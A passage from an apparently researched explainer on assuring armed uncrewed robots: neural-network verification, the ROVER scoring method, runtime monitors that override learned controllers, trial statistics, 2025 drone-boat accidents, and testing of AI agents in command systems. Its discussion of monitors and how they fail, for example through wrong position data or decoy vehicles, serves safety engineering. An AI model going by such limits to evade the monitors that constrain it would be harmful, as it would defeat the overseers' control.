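where P is firing power, the other letters are the five inputs, and ∧ means "and". Power may be on in one combination and must be off in the other 31. A tester can apply all 32 to the control logic in a few minutes, and if every result is right, no untested combination remains.

The check is complete only for what the rule covers. It doesn't show that the inputs are true. For example, a stuck switch can indicate that the crew is clear when someone is still in front of the barrel. If the logic also remembers earlier inputs, the order of events matters, so the tester must also try the 32 × 31 = 992 possible changes from one combination to another. The rule itself may also be wrong. Under this formula, power returns as soon as a lost link recovers, provided the key is still turned and the other permissions are present. If users need the operator to give a fresh command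 after every break, the logic fails validation even though it passes verification.

A grey-scale picture from the robot's camera, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, has 307,200 pixels, each recorded in eight bits as one of 256 shades. There are therefore 2^2,457,600 possible pictures, a number with about 740,000 digits, so it is impossible to test them all.

The main obstacle to proof is that no written specification identifies which of the 2^2,457,600 possible pictures show a lawful target, so there is no statement to prove. The number of pictures is a lesser obstacle, because a proof can cover all of them without examining any. For example, each picture has 307,200 brightness values between 0 and 255, so their sum can be no more than 307,200 × 255 = 78,336,000.

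Nobody could write one for single pictures, either, because some of the facts that decide whether an attack is lawful are outside the picture. A covered truck can look the same whether it carries soldiers or refugees, and a picture of a tank may not show that its crew has just surrendered by radio. An operator looking at the screen has the same problem, but may also have orders, reports from other units and a memory of what the truck did ten minutes earlier.

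### What a proof about a neural network proves

Engineers can still formally verify some properties of a trained network, which means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range. Many networks consist of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A very small network can show how this works. Suppose two sensors on the tracked robot measure the distance to the same wall and give readings *x* and *y* in metres. One unit computes *x* − *y* and passes it on if it is positive. A second unit does the same with *y* − *x*. The network outputs the sum of the two. The claim to prove is that the output is at most 0.1 whenever the readings differ by at most 0.1.

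The proof looks for a counterexample, a pair of readings that meets the condition and breaks the claim. Each unit is either on (passing on a positive number) or off (passing on zero), so there are four cases:

- If both units are off, the output is zero.
- If only the first is on, the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 0.1.
- If only the second is on, the output is *y* − *x*, which is at most 0.1.
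- Both cannot be on, because *x* would have to be larger than *y* and *y* larger than *x*.

No case contains a counterexample, so the claim is true for infinitely many pairs of readings.

The number of cases doubles with every unit, so a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a method that splits a unit into separate cases only when the proof requires it, which avoids splitting most units. They tested it on 45 experimental networks for a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, each with 300 units. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed, and chose one of five pieces of advice, such as a weak left turn or "clear of conflict".

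One rule was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks follow this rule. They also found an input that made a network break a different rule. Designers can use such a counterexample to retrain the network or restrict its use before it flies.

Later tools are faster because they start by calculating rough limits on the outputs. In the sensor example, each unit can output at most 0.1, so the sum is at most 0.2. This limit is quick to calculate but too loose to prove the claim, so the tool would then split the units into cases as before. By combining the two steps, such tools can prove properties of image classifiers much larger than the aircraft networks. One of these tools, α,β-CROWN, won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2025.

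In their survey of the field, Sakano, An and colleagues (*ROVER*, 2025) write that verification methods which need access to a controller's internal model struggle with the scale and complexity of learned controllers. For the tracked robot, the lack of a specification matters more than scale. An engineer can't define "military truck" as a range of pixel values. The aircraft networks received five numbers with a physical meaning, so an engineer could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds.

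Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore mostly prove instead that the label given to one particular picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than, say, two shades. Such a proof covers as many as 5^307,200 pictures, because each pixel can stay the same or move one or two shades up or down, but it doesn't show that the label is right. If the robot's detector labels a farm truck with a pipe rack as a rocket launcher, a successful proof means that it will make the same mistake in every picture the proof covers.

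If a person confirms that the original picture is labelled correctly, the proof establishes that the near copies are identified correctly too. This has some use against an enemy who tries to fool the detector with changes too small for people to see. The proof does not cover the same truck after it has turned by ten degrees, driven through mud or parked under a tree, because each of these changes many pixels by far more than two shades. Almost every picture taken on a mission differs from the checked pictures by this much.

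### Scoring a robot from the outside

Regulators often have to judge a robot without being able to inspect its software. ROVER, a method Sakano and colleagues presented in November 2025, uses only recordings of what the robot does. A regulator first translates safety rules into signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measurements may change over time. It can express rules such as "If the operator sends a stop command, the gun loses power within half a second."

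A program then scores every recorded run against every rule. A positive score is the margin by which the robot kept the rule, and a negative score is the amount by which it broke it. For a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, the score is 90 minus the highest speed in the run, so a run that peaks at 102 gets −12. The regulator looks at the overall score, the average violation and the worst violation, and tells the designers which behaviour to improve.

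Sakano and colleagues tried this on software trained to drive in the video game *Mario Kart* and on software for a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. After the first scores, the designers changed what the training rewarded and trained the software further. The scores for the worst violation use a different scale for each rule, so the before and after figures can be compared only within a row.

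| Rule | Runs that kept it, before | Runs that kept it, after | Worst violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12, −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8% | 99% | −19, −19 |
| Game: do not accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14, −2.14 |
| Robot: avoid long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 time steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66, −0.88 |
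| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 time steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23, −0.22 |

The share of runs that kept the rule rose for all six rules, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. The paper's summary gives 43.8, apparently because a caption lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 points when the table above it shows 27. For three of the rules, the worst violation did not change. For example, the software learned to return to the track in 99% of runs, but its worst failure was as bad as before. This would be good progress for a delivery robot, but for an armed robot the worst run matters more than the average.

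In the trial on a real TurtleBot3, the retrained software took a smoother path than the original but turned more often than it had in simulation. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in the real world, which matches the simulated gain for sharp turns, but the account of the real trial compares only the paths.

ROVER, which Sakano and colleagues call a verification method, checks behaviour against a written specification, but only in the runs that took place. They say it does not address rare events or how completely the runs cover the possible situations. It is therefore closer to a carefully marked test than to the proofs about the aircraft networks. A buyer who cannot inspect a supplier's software could reject a robot that fails ROVER's checks, but would need much more evidence than a pass to accept one.

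### A simple program that watches a complex one

If nobody can prove that a learned component will behave correctly, engineers can try to limit the consequences when it doesn't. A runtime monitor is a simple, separately checked program that watches a complex one and overrides it when a limit is crossed. Usually, a complex controller drives the robot during normal operation, and a switching rule determines when a simple controller takes over. The simple controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly, can do only one or two things, such as braking. It puts the robot into a safe state, such as standing still with no power to the gun.

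This design is attractive because engineers only have to prove that the switch to the simple controller always happens early enough and that the simple controller can reach the safe state from there, without proving anything about the complex controller.

How early a monitor must intervene to keep a robot inside its permitted area can be calculated. Suppose a tracked robot travels towards the edge at 5 metres per second. The monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the robot then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. It covers up to 0.5 metres before the next check, 1 metre before the brakes respond, and 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking. If the measured position may be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor has to intervene 9.5 metres before the edge. On mud that halves the braking force, the braking distance doubles to 10 metres and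 the required distance rises to 14.5 metres. A monitor set for dry ground would let the robot cross the edge, even though the monitor's program contains no error.

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a monitor of this kind for uncrewed ground vehicles. The monitor enforces rules that can vary with the mission and with how close people are, and it can slow or stop a vehicle that breaks one. It is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems, so testers can check the vehicle's safe behaviour separately. The first vehicle to use it was the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator. The institute reports no test results, so its description is evidence that the design is feasible but does not show how often the monitor acts when it should.

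Aircraft provide better evidence. The F-16 fighter has an automatic system that prevents it from flying into the ground. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When there is just enough room left to recover, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted during a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a supersonic dive. The US Air Force began using the system in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

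The complex controller in this case is a fighter pilot, whom nobody can formally verify, and the system works without that verification. Its task is also easier because the forbidden outcome, hitting the ground, is easy to define and measure, and because a climb is almost always safer than a crash. An armed robot may not have such an obvious safe state. Standing still with firing power off is right on a training range, but on a railway crossing or in an ambush it may get people killed. Users are also tempted to switch off a monitor that intervenes too readily, which is one reason the F-16 system waits until the last moment.

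*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, includes a template safety argument for a monitor in a system with at least one learned component. An assurance case for the tracked robot would need such an argument, which would have to show, among other things, that the monitor does not depend on the component it checks. If the monitor gets the robot's position from the program that steers it, and that position is wrong, the monitor will not detect the wrong turns that result.

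### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor works when the limit is a number that the robot can measure without understanding what is going on around it.

| Limit | What the monitor compares | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Wheel or track speed with a maximum | The tracks slip, so the measured speed is wrong |
| Area | Position with a map | The position is wrong, or the map is out of date |
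| Firing sector | The gun's direction with permitted angles | Somebody walks into the sector, or a bullet ricochets out of it |
| Time | A clock with the end of the approved period | The situation changes before the period ends |
| Who the target is | No simple measurement exists | The classifier or the operator mistakes a civilian for an enemy |

Some limits in the example requirement's operating envelope are easier to monitor than others. A monitor can check that the robot is on its four-kilometre road, that it is daylight, that the mission has lasted less than six hours and, with a suitable instrument, that visibility is at least a kilometre. The limit of ten civilian vehicles a day is harder to check, because the monitor would have to recognise a civilian vehicle. It could instead count every vehicle and cut the gun's power after the tenth. That would be safe and easy to check, but an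 enemy could disarm the robot by sending ten vehicles of any kind down the road.

Engineers could add a second classifier to check the first one's targets, but it would also be a learned component without a written specification. If both had learned from similar pictures, both might mistake a water tanker for a military vehicle. The second classifier may reduce mistakes, and tests could show by how much, but engineers cannot check it completely as they can a simple program. The monitor can also block shots at friendly vehicles that carry a transmitter it recognises. However, a missing signal does not identify an enemy, because civilians do not carry these transmitters and a friendly vehicle's transmitter may be broken.

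A monitor reduces the harm from a wrong choice of target mainly by restricting where and when the robot can fire. If the permitted firing sector contains only a closed minefield, there are very few civilians for the robot to misidentify. On a busy street, the same monitor will let the robot shoot the wrong person if that person is within the permitted sector, even when the monitor is working perfectly.

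MIL-STD-882E leads to a similar result. Slides published through the NDIA grade software for one identified hazard at a time, so the same program can fall into different categories for different hazards. A monitor on the firing sector gives an independent device time to act before the software swings the gun towards its own crew, which puts the software in the semi-autonomous category for that hazard. If the software also selects targets and fires without anyone else's consent, the monitor cannot detect a wrong target, so the software stays in the autonomous category for that hazard. Both categories require the full set of checks when someone could die. A monitor therefore makes the robot safer, but the software must still be analysed.

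### Software that keeps learning

US military safety engineers dealt with these problems while revising the 2007 guide for uncrewed systems. Alex (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, lists AI and the verification of autonomous functions among the "critical gaps" for which no substantive safety guidance existed. Demmick and Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, presented the revised precepts at the same conference. They explained that a person checks that the robot stays within bounds in a semi-autonomous mode, but in a fully autonomous mode separate deterministic software should do this in real time, or at least alert someone. They warned that without such software, hazards may increase when autonomous functions come up with novel solutions.

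One precept requires designers to separate non-deterministic software from safety-critical software, both physically and functionally. On the tracked robot, the classifier would run on one computer and the program that controls firing power would run on another with its own memory, so that a crash or overload in the classifier could not turn on the gun. The principle is sound, and the 32-case check depends on it, because the check's result holds only if nothing else can change the logic.

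The precept is less well worded. It could be read as requiring no partition for a classifier with fixed settings, because the classifier is deterministic, but requiring one for a harmless program that waits a random few seconds. It is probably meant to cover software whose behaviour nobody can fully specify, and designers would do well to read it that way.

A second precept concerns the "learning mode", in which the robot changes its behaviour during use. The operator must switch this mode on or off during a mission to avoid unsafe conditions. Switching it off stops further changes but does not undo what the robot has already learned. The precept also relies on the operator to notice in time that learning has become dangerous, perhaps while under fire. Leaving the mode off for the whole mission would be simpler, but the robot could not adapt to snow or a new kind of camouflage until it returned.

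Another precept is that newly learned behaviour should not affect the robot's safety functions until someone has validated it. The robot could record its experience during a mission, and engineers could afterwards train a copy of the software, test it and install it once they had approved it. This partly answers Wallach's objection to systems that learn constantly, because the armed robot's software changes only after testing. But every update needs new tests, and an army that wants weekly updates will be under pressure to keep the tests short.

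Target recognition should count as a safety function. If the term covers only the brakes, the stop command and the gun's power supply, the precept would allow a robot to change what it classifies as an enemy vehicle mid-mission. The engineers partly closed this gap with another precept, which allows autonomous functions to select and engage only targets that a person has defined beforehand. But if the definition is something like "enemy trucks", the classifier still determines which trucks are the enemy's, and its classifications could change as it learns.

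Demmick and Fornoff also showed a chart that labels ordinary data processing verifiable and machine learning "Non-Verifiable". *Reluplex* had shown the year before that this was too sweeping, since engineers can prove some properties of some trained networks. The label is nearly accurate for a network that picks targets from camera pictures. Engineers can verify the computer that runs the network, the logic that powers the gun and the monitor that limits the firing sector, but they have to estimate from tests how often the network chooses the wrong target.

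## What tests can and cannot show about an armed robot

A test programme usually starts with single parts and ends with soldiers using the complete robot, and each stage reveals faults that the others miss. Even a long programme with no failures can show only that the robot's failure rate is probably below a certain limit, which a short formula gives.

### From the workbench to the field

Engineers test components first because they can control all the conditions on a workbench. They can switch the relay that powers the tracked robot's gun 100,000 times in a week, heat it, shake it, and deliberately introduce faults such as a broken wire or a corrupted message. The same tests would be slow and dangerous with a loaded gun on a moving vehicle. Engineers can also run the classifier on a million stored pictures that people have labelled. But bench tests miss faults that arise between parts. For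 example, the camera and the gun mount may each pass their tests, yet the gun's first burst could shake the camera so badly that the classifier receives only blurred pictures.

In simulation, the robot's software controls a virtual vehicle in a virtual landscape. Testers can create situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of the gun. They can also repeat a scene exactly and change one detail. If the robot holds its fire at noon and shoots when the sun is low, they know the change in light caused it to shoot. On a real road, the dust and traffic would have changed as well.

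A firing range exposes the robot to real physical conditions, including ones the simulator's programmers did not think of. Mud builds up on a lens, a connector works loose after 200 rounds, and a hot barrel makes the air shimmer in front of the camera. But range trials are expensive, so few are run, and testers do not send civilians past a loaded robot. The targets are usually empty vehicles or plywood shapes, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real people and occupied vehicles.

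Trials with soldiers show what happens when people who did not design the robot use it in bad weather and alongside other duties. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, US Army units that tried the Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter made by the weapons company Anduril, praised its performance in the cold but found that its power management in extreme cold needed work.

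A short trial may reveal little about how well soldiers catch the software's mistakes. If the classifier mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 and a soldier checks 400 labels, the soldier has a 67% chance of never seeing a wrong one. Testers therefore have to plant wrong labels among the right ones, preferably without telling the soldiers how many, because someone who expects mistakes looks harder for them.

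Once fielded, robots face conditions that testers did not arrange, such as years of wear, careless repairs and an enemy who has watched them work. In September 2026, Iran claimed to have captured a US underwater drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*, identified it as an older Anduril vehicle that had stopped working before the Iranians took it.

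A fleet also gathers experience quickly. If a hundred tracked robots each met ten civilian vehicles a day, they would have 300,000 encounters in 300 days. But at the highest rate the example requirement allows, a robot would fire on a civilian vehicle in about three of these encounters. The army might not count all three, because the crew may never learn who was in the vehicle.

An army can get some of this experience more safely by running the targeting software in the background while an operator makes every decision, then comparing the software's choices with the operator's. A disagreement means at least one of them was wrong. The comparison can't detect mistakes they share, such as both taking a farm truck for a rocket launcher.

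### How many trials without a failure

Suppose testers want to claim that the robot fails in fewer than one trial in 1,000. Let *p* be that rate and *n* the number of trials. If the true failure rate were exactly *p*, the robot would get through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can make the claim with 95% confidence if a robot that bad would have at most a 5% chance of a flawless run:

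(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the robot needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so a tester can estimate the number of trials by dividing three by the rate.

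A failure raises the number of trials needed. To allow for one failure, testers add the probability of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), to the left-hand side of the first inequality and find the smallest *n* that keeps the sum at or below 5%.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below one in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
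| Below one in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Below one in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |
| Below one in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan to pass a robot if it completes 2,995 trials without a failure, but after one failure they extend the test to 4,742 trials and pass the robot if it doesn't fail again. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. In practice, the engineers will probably want to repair the fault, and the earlier trials did not test the repaired robot.

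The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a robot that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough. That probability also depends on how good such robots usually are. Many good robots will not pass. A robot that fails once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

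The example requirement allows the tracked robot to fire on a civilian vehicle in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. A single robot would need about four and a half years to complete the trials, at one staged encounter every two minutes for six hours a day. The limit on firing without a decision is fewer than one in a million missions. Testing that would take a hundred robots 82 years, with each robot running one mission a day.

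Engineers can avoid running millions of trials on the gun's power supply because they know how it works. Suppose the gun can fire without a decision only if two separate barriers fail in the same mission. If each fails in fewer than one mission in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together in fewer than one in a million. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each barrier are more than enough to support that figure, whereas testing the pair together would take three million.

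The saving depends on the barriers being independent. If water gets into both at once in one mission in 100,000, the combined rate could be 11 times the limit, and 3,000 trials of each would probably not reveal it. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that armed forces already rely on analysis in this way when they field systems containing explosives or propellants. The analyses typically put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, figures that trials could never confirm. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

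No similar analysis divides the choice of target into independent parts, whether software or a person makes the choice. An army would need the same 300,000 encounters to show by trials alone that operators fire on a civilian vehicle in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters. The operators would also get tired, get bored and learn during the test.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, their conditions resemble those of use, and the robot stays the same. A good test range can come close to meeting these requirements, but they won't hold in a war.

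Trials are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the chances in the next. Suppose testers drive each of 60 civilian vehicles past the robot 5,000 times, for a total of 300,000 encounters. If the classifier gives a vehicle the same label on every pass, the testers have only 60 independent trials. If the robot misidentifies none of the vehicles, they can claim only that it misidentifies fewer than about 5% of vehicles of the sort they sampled.

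Adding robots doesn't protect against failure if they all run the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. War makes this worse because its events come in clusters. If refugees leave a town in 400 overloaded vehicles in one afternoon, and overloaded vehicles confuse the classifier, the failures will be clustered too.

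The results also apply only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose the robot fires on half the farm trucks with pipe racks that it encounters. If one civilian vehicle in 100,000 on the test road is such a truck, the robot will fire wrongly once in 200,000 encounters and should pass. In a farming district where one vehicle in 50 is such a truck, the same robot will fire wrongly once in 100 encounters. An enemy can cause this kind of change on purpose, for instance by moving weapons in civilian trucks so that military and civilian vehicles look more alike.

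Anduril's experience in Ukraine is a milder example. Early in the war, the company sent about 40 Ghost drones, the predecessors of the Ghost X. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt the drones' flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone had problems with jamming at the time. If so, nobody's earlier tests had been enough like the war.

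Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will not work for complex autonomous systems because testers cannot draw a representative sample of situations without knowing how often each will occur. For these systems, testers probably won't know that even without an enemy. The paper gives equal weight to the "state-space explosion", meaning that the possible combinations of inputs, memory, missions and actions are too numerous to test. That argument seems weaker, because the sample size needed doesn't depend on the number of possible situations, just as a pollster needs about as many answers in a large country as in a small one. But testers can't sample the way a pollster draws names from a list of voters, because they have no list of the situations a war will bring.

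Software updates break the remaining assumption. An army that retrained its classifier every week and took the formula literally would need 300,000 new encounters a week. Engineers can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures and examining every label that has changed. This catches known problems that have come back, but it can't show how the new version treats objects that aren't in those pictures.

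Hardware changes too. The test ship *Defiant*, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA designed to spend up to a year at sea without a crew, covered another 1,000 nautical miles on its own before returning to port in September 2025. Engineers then made several changes to improve its reliability, and by late March 2026 the ship was in acceptance trials for new versions of its navigation and machinery software. The changes presumably improved the ship, but they also made those 1,000 miles weaker evidence of how it will behave, and nobody can say exactly how much weaker.

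### Whether simulation can supply the missing trials

Developers can respond to these numbers by testing in simulation. A computer can run 500 copies of the robot's software at once, each in its own virtual landscape. If each encounter takes 30 seconds, the copies will finish 300,000 in five hours, and developers can repeat the tests after every update.

Simulated runs are evidence about the real robot only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real world, so testers have to validate the simulator. They stage a set of encounters on the range, recreate each one in the simulator, and compare the results. They should keep some encounters back while the programmers adjust the simulator, since it may reproduce the scenes it was tuned to and still be wrong about others. They have to compare individual failures as well as totals. The classifier might mislabel 20 of 200 vehicles on the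 range because of dust, and 20 of 200 in the simulator because of oddly drawn shadows. The error rates would match, but testers could not use the simulator to predict what happens on a dusty day.

Validation runs into the same formula. Real failures are either of a kind that the simulator reproduces or of a kind that it doesn't, so

real failure rate = rate of reproduced failures + rate of missed failures

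A billion simulated encounters can show that failures the simulator reproduces are very rare, but they provide no information about failures it misses. If 2,995 real encounters produce no failure that the simulator missed, testers can claim with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. To show that the total failure rate is below one in 100,000, they still need about 300,000 real encounters, or some other good reason to believe that the simulator leaves out nothing important.

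Engineers understand some parts of a robot, such as its braking on dry concrete, well enough to trust a calculation between the speeds they have measured. They have much less reason to trust a simulator's pictures of a village market. If the programmers never thought of a truck with a pipe rack, it won't appear however many times the simulation runs. Simulators also tend to leave out slow damage to lenses and cables, the fear and boredom of the people involved, and the ideas of an enemy who wants the robot to fail. Even a small robot in an empty room can behave differently than it does in simulation, as the TurtleBot3 did when it turned more often on a real floor.

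Simulation is much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. Testers can fill a virtual road with objects that are rare on real roads and have a program search for the lighting and angles that make the robot fail. When the program finds a failure, they can stage the same scene on a test range, and if the real robot also fails, they have confirmed the problem.

Testers can use simulation results to estimate how often the robot will wrongly fire. If it fires on 1% of simulated horse-drawn carts, and one real vehicle in 10,000 is a cart, carts will add one wrongful engagement per million vehicles encountered. But testers have to measure the share of carts in real traffic, and a fuel shortage could multiply that share within weeks.

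Sparrow and colleagues also regard simulation as essential. They want to use it to explore the range of decisions a machine might make, whereas engineers are used to exploring physical limits such as top speed. They list such simulation among the open challenges, so they do not treat it as an existing substitute for trials.

### Finding out why a robot failed

The IDA paper argues that testers will never see enough missions to rely on success or failure alone, so they must also find out how the machine reached each decision. Sparrow and colleagues divide the process into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. If the tracked robot fires on a water tanker, the camera may have failed, or the classifier may have mistaken the tank for a missile. The label may have been right, but the software may have wrongly inferred that any vehicle leaving the road was attacking. Or the perception and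 reasoning may both have been correct, but the software selected the wrong action, firing when it should have waited. Each fault needs a different repair, but testers cannot tell them apart just by watching the robot fire.

Sparrow and colleagues use accidents on public roads to show why this is hard. Two Tesla cars in semi-autonomous mode had driven into stationary fire engines at 60 miles an hour, and a self-driving Uber test car had killed a pedestrian at night although a safety driver was on board. When they wrote the paper, investigators had not yet established whether hardware, faulty software or deliberate design choices had caused the accidents.

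Diagnosing how the robot's software reaches its decisions can make each trial more informative. If testers know that the robot recognises a rocket launcher by its tubes, they can test it on trucks carrying pipes. If it has learned to rely on the concrete under all the launchers in its training pictures, a hundred successes on the same concrete show almost nothing about whether it can recognise launchers elsewhere. Diagnosis requires instruments that record what happens inside the software and an account of what good reasoning looks like there. The paper describes both as work still to do.

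Sparrow and colleagues exempt simple systems from this. Ordinary tests are enough for anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. They are also enough for the tracked robot's speed limit and the logic that powers its gun. Apart from the operator, a robot under pure remote control consists mostly of such simple parts.

A system in which a classifier proposes targets and a person approves them may be no easier to test than a fully autonomous one. According to the paper, the number of possible situations grows even faster when people and machines share perception, reasoning and choice. Testers then have to experiment with real operators, or people very like them, while the design can still change.

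### Boats and drones that failed in 2025

In 2025, US tests of uncrewed boats produced several failures that component tests would probably not have revealed. On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of a harbour in California when one drone started its engine, then overtook and capsized the boat towing it. That boat's captain fell into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

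Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone, a 16-foot boat called a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), ran software from the defence contractor L3Harris. The test was of this software, but a safety lock was supposed to keep it off until the boats were well out to sea. An operator on the dock disabled the lock by mistake.

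Once switched on, the software had to keep the drone 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it. The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side. The towboat capsized, and the drone then turned back towards it, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out. All this took three minutes, and the captain of the towboat could not take control of the drone.

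The 80-metre rule is sensible and might well have worked perfectly in an open-water test. It became dangerous because of a rope, a mistaken message and a captain who had no stop button, and the problem became visible only when testers brought the whole arrangement together. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block such commands and a clearer display of their current mode. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved it could control a mix of uncrewed craft.

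The drone carried no live ammunition, which was a sensible precaution in the circumstances. Manson writes that the people running the programme were not yet comfortable putting any on an uncrewed vessel.

A different fault had stopped a group of boats the month before. The Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's control software, when some rejected their inputs and idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Crews towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software's configuration.

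Idling can be an unsafe state for a boat, because a group of boats adrift in the dark is a hazard to everyone else. In July a drone boat stalled in another test off California, and a second one ran into its side and flew over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cited one person with direct knowledge who blamed both this accident and the one in June on a combination of software failures and human error. It also reported that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

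In November, two of Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry munitions, crashed during US Air Force tests in Florida. One fell 8,000 feet after an aircraft released it. Anduril told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. If those were the only crashes in 2,000 hours, and every hour carried the same risk, we could be 95% confident that the crash rate was below about one per 318 hours. But Reuters could not find out how many other flights had failed, so outsiders cannot work out the real rate. Official reports may not help either. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, two members of Congress have complained that Defense Secretary Hegseth classified the Pentagon test office's weapons reports, which used to be public.

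Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril's broader reply is "we do fail … a lot" and that the company learns by failing. More than 200 of its engineers carry out thousands of tests a year, and the company says it fixed the fault in the boats before testing resumed. This is a fair defence of testing, because a developer who never has a failure is probably testing too gently, and a count of failures without the number of tests is not evidence that a design is bad.

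The company also argues that giving soldiers "an 85 percent solution" today is better than giving them a perfect one too late. That may be right for a reconnaissance drone that fails to reach its destination 15% of the time. But for behaviour that the requirement rules out, such as firing on a civilian vehicle, the acceptable failure rate is thousands of times lower. Fixing each fault as it appears also doesn't show how many remain.

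### Software that acts in many steps

Military software is also becoming harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An AI agent here is a program built around a large AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own sources and tools, and may remember earlier work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current testing methods can give in such systems.

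Researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the practices, they inferred eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, which they sorted into four groups. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

The study covers command software, not armed robots, and it excludes rule-based programs and classical machine learning, so a robot with a frozen classifier is outside its scope. The last column of the table is a judgement about which problems such a robot shares.

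| Group | What established testing assumes | Does the problem carry over to a robot with a frozen classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and try a sample from each | Partly: the robot has few possible actions, but nobody can list the kinds of picture that the classifier treats alike |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Yes: the road and the enemy supply the inputs |
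| Specifiability | The system's connections to other systems are fixed before use | Mostly not, unless somebody adds a new data link |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Yes |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change to the system | Partly: the software stays the same, but lenses wear and surroundings change |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Mostly not, if people set the list of targets |
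| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did in its own tests | Yes: recoil can blur the pictures of a good camera |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to stop it | Yes, wherever the design relies on an operator to step in |

Classes of behaviour can mislead testers when they are too broad. In one of the study's invented scenarios, software proposes moving two army units: a maintenance unit changing its support area, and the unit protecting the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester might put both moves in the class "reassign a unit" and try only the harmless one. For the tracked robot, "turn the gun to the left" is an equally poor class if it includes turning towards the loading crew as well as towards an empty field.

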